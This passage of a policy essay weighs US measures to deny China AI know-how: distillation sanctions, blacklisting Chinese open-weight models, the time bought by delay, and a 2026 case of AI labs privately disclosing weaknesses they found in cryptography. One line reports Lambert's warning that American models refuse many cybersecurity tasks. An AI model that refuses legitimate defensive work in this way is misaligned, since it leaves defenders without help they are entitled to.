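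Encryption controls probably failed because foreign programmers could write equally good software. The Soviet bloc had fewer alternative suppliers of computers, since many of the best manufacturers were in CoCom countries. AI is closer to encryption, because Chinese developers publish strong models and some of their own methods. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI. The United States can deny China only the know-how that American companies alone have.

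### What the delay costs and how to use it

In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Fedasiuk wants stronger measures, but only against developers that extract answers by deception on an industrial scale, and he argues that Washington already has the legal powers it needs. He would not ban distillation itself, because any customer can turn answers into training data, and a ban would protect two or three large companies while harming everyone else. He expects even successful enforcement to "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

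Sanctions of this kind would at least give companies that want to do business abroad more reason to be honest. They would have less effect on a developer that sells mainly in China, and none on the know-how that Chinese researchers develop themselves.

Lambert opposes a different measure, cutting Americans off from Chinese open-weight models. Commerce officials considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and the White House considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Lambert warns that Americans would have only models that refuse many cybersecurity tasks, while attackers abroad used capable Chinese models to probe American defences. He also expects restrictions to slow research and mislead people into thinking they no longer need to prepare.

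The warning is persuasive about defence. A blacklist would not take a published model away from anyone outside the United States, and probably not from criminals inside it. It could still reduce Chinese developers' income and influence, but that is a separate aim from stopping the spread of dangerous abilities.

Lambert thinks it is safest for the strongest models to stay closed for several months before open-weight models match them, and he calls this gap a "natural buffer". But he considers three, six or nine months very short, and he expects open models to reach every important level of capability eventually, regardless of the law.

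In 2025, Toner similarly argued against making nonproliferation the main response to AI misuse, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling and controls would have to become ever more intrusive. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $17 million in a year and under $500,000 in three. Toner would use the time before a capability becomes cheap to prepare for it, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

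Delay is therefore most useful when somebody has a specific task to finish, and much less useful if everyone carries on as before. A six-month delay is long enough to fix known software flaws or to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers.

### Whether denial speeds up the rival

Denying a rival technology can push it to develop its own. Weldon describes research on American export restrictions against China in the 2000s and 2010s. Chinese imports of the restricted goods fell at first, but the affected firms then spent more on research and took out more patents. According to CSIS, American limits on computer processors in the early 2000s similarly encouraged China to build its own chip industry. CSIS also says that China accelerated its space programme after the United States restricted satellite exports, and that it now launches more satellites than the United States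 does.

Cutting off leaks of know-how might have the same effect, since spying seems to have replaced some of East Germany's own research. But a rival that is already trying as hard as it can can't speed up much. Chinese AI developers had strong reasons to catch up before anyone in Washington proposed sanctions, and a shortage of chips limits how much more research they can do. Cutting off know-how would probably slow them for some months but leave them more self-sufficient a few years later. The delay may be worth that only if one expects the next year or two to decide the competition.

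China could also retaliate, and its government has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to hold back Chinese models. Retaliation could hurt American companies, so it is a drawback of denying China know-how even if the denial does not speed up Chinese research.

### The cryptography findings

A discovery about encryption tested these arguments in 2026. From the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help to break encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies agreed to pause.

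Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also said they would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and would finish critical systems earlier.

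The companies could not warn people without giving away part of the secret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty of alerting the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. On 2 December the NSA urged a faster move to the new standards, and eight large technology companies backed the call. Rivals now know that the weaknesses exist and can infer roughly where to look from the advice to switch, but they still have to find the method.

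Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Anthropic did this with a separate set of results on the mathematics behind some of the new standards, sharing them privately in November before publishing them at the end of that month.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the facts support her argument. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, and no trade secret law or export control prohibits a Chinese laboratory from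 doing its own mathematics.

Although two American companies made the discovery independently, a Chinese one won't necessarily follow at once. If the Americans made their discoveries in August 2026 and a Chinese developer is four to eight months behind, it could find the same weaknesses between December 2026 and April 2027. It might take somewhat longer, because the Americans used unreleased models and Chinese developers are further behind those. Anthropic and OpenAI might finish protecting their own systems by then, but banks, hospitals and governments that take years to replace their encryption would still be vulnerable, even if nobody leaked the method.
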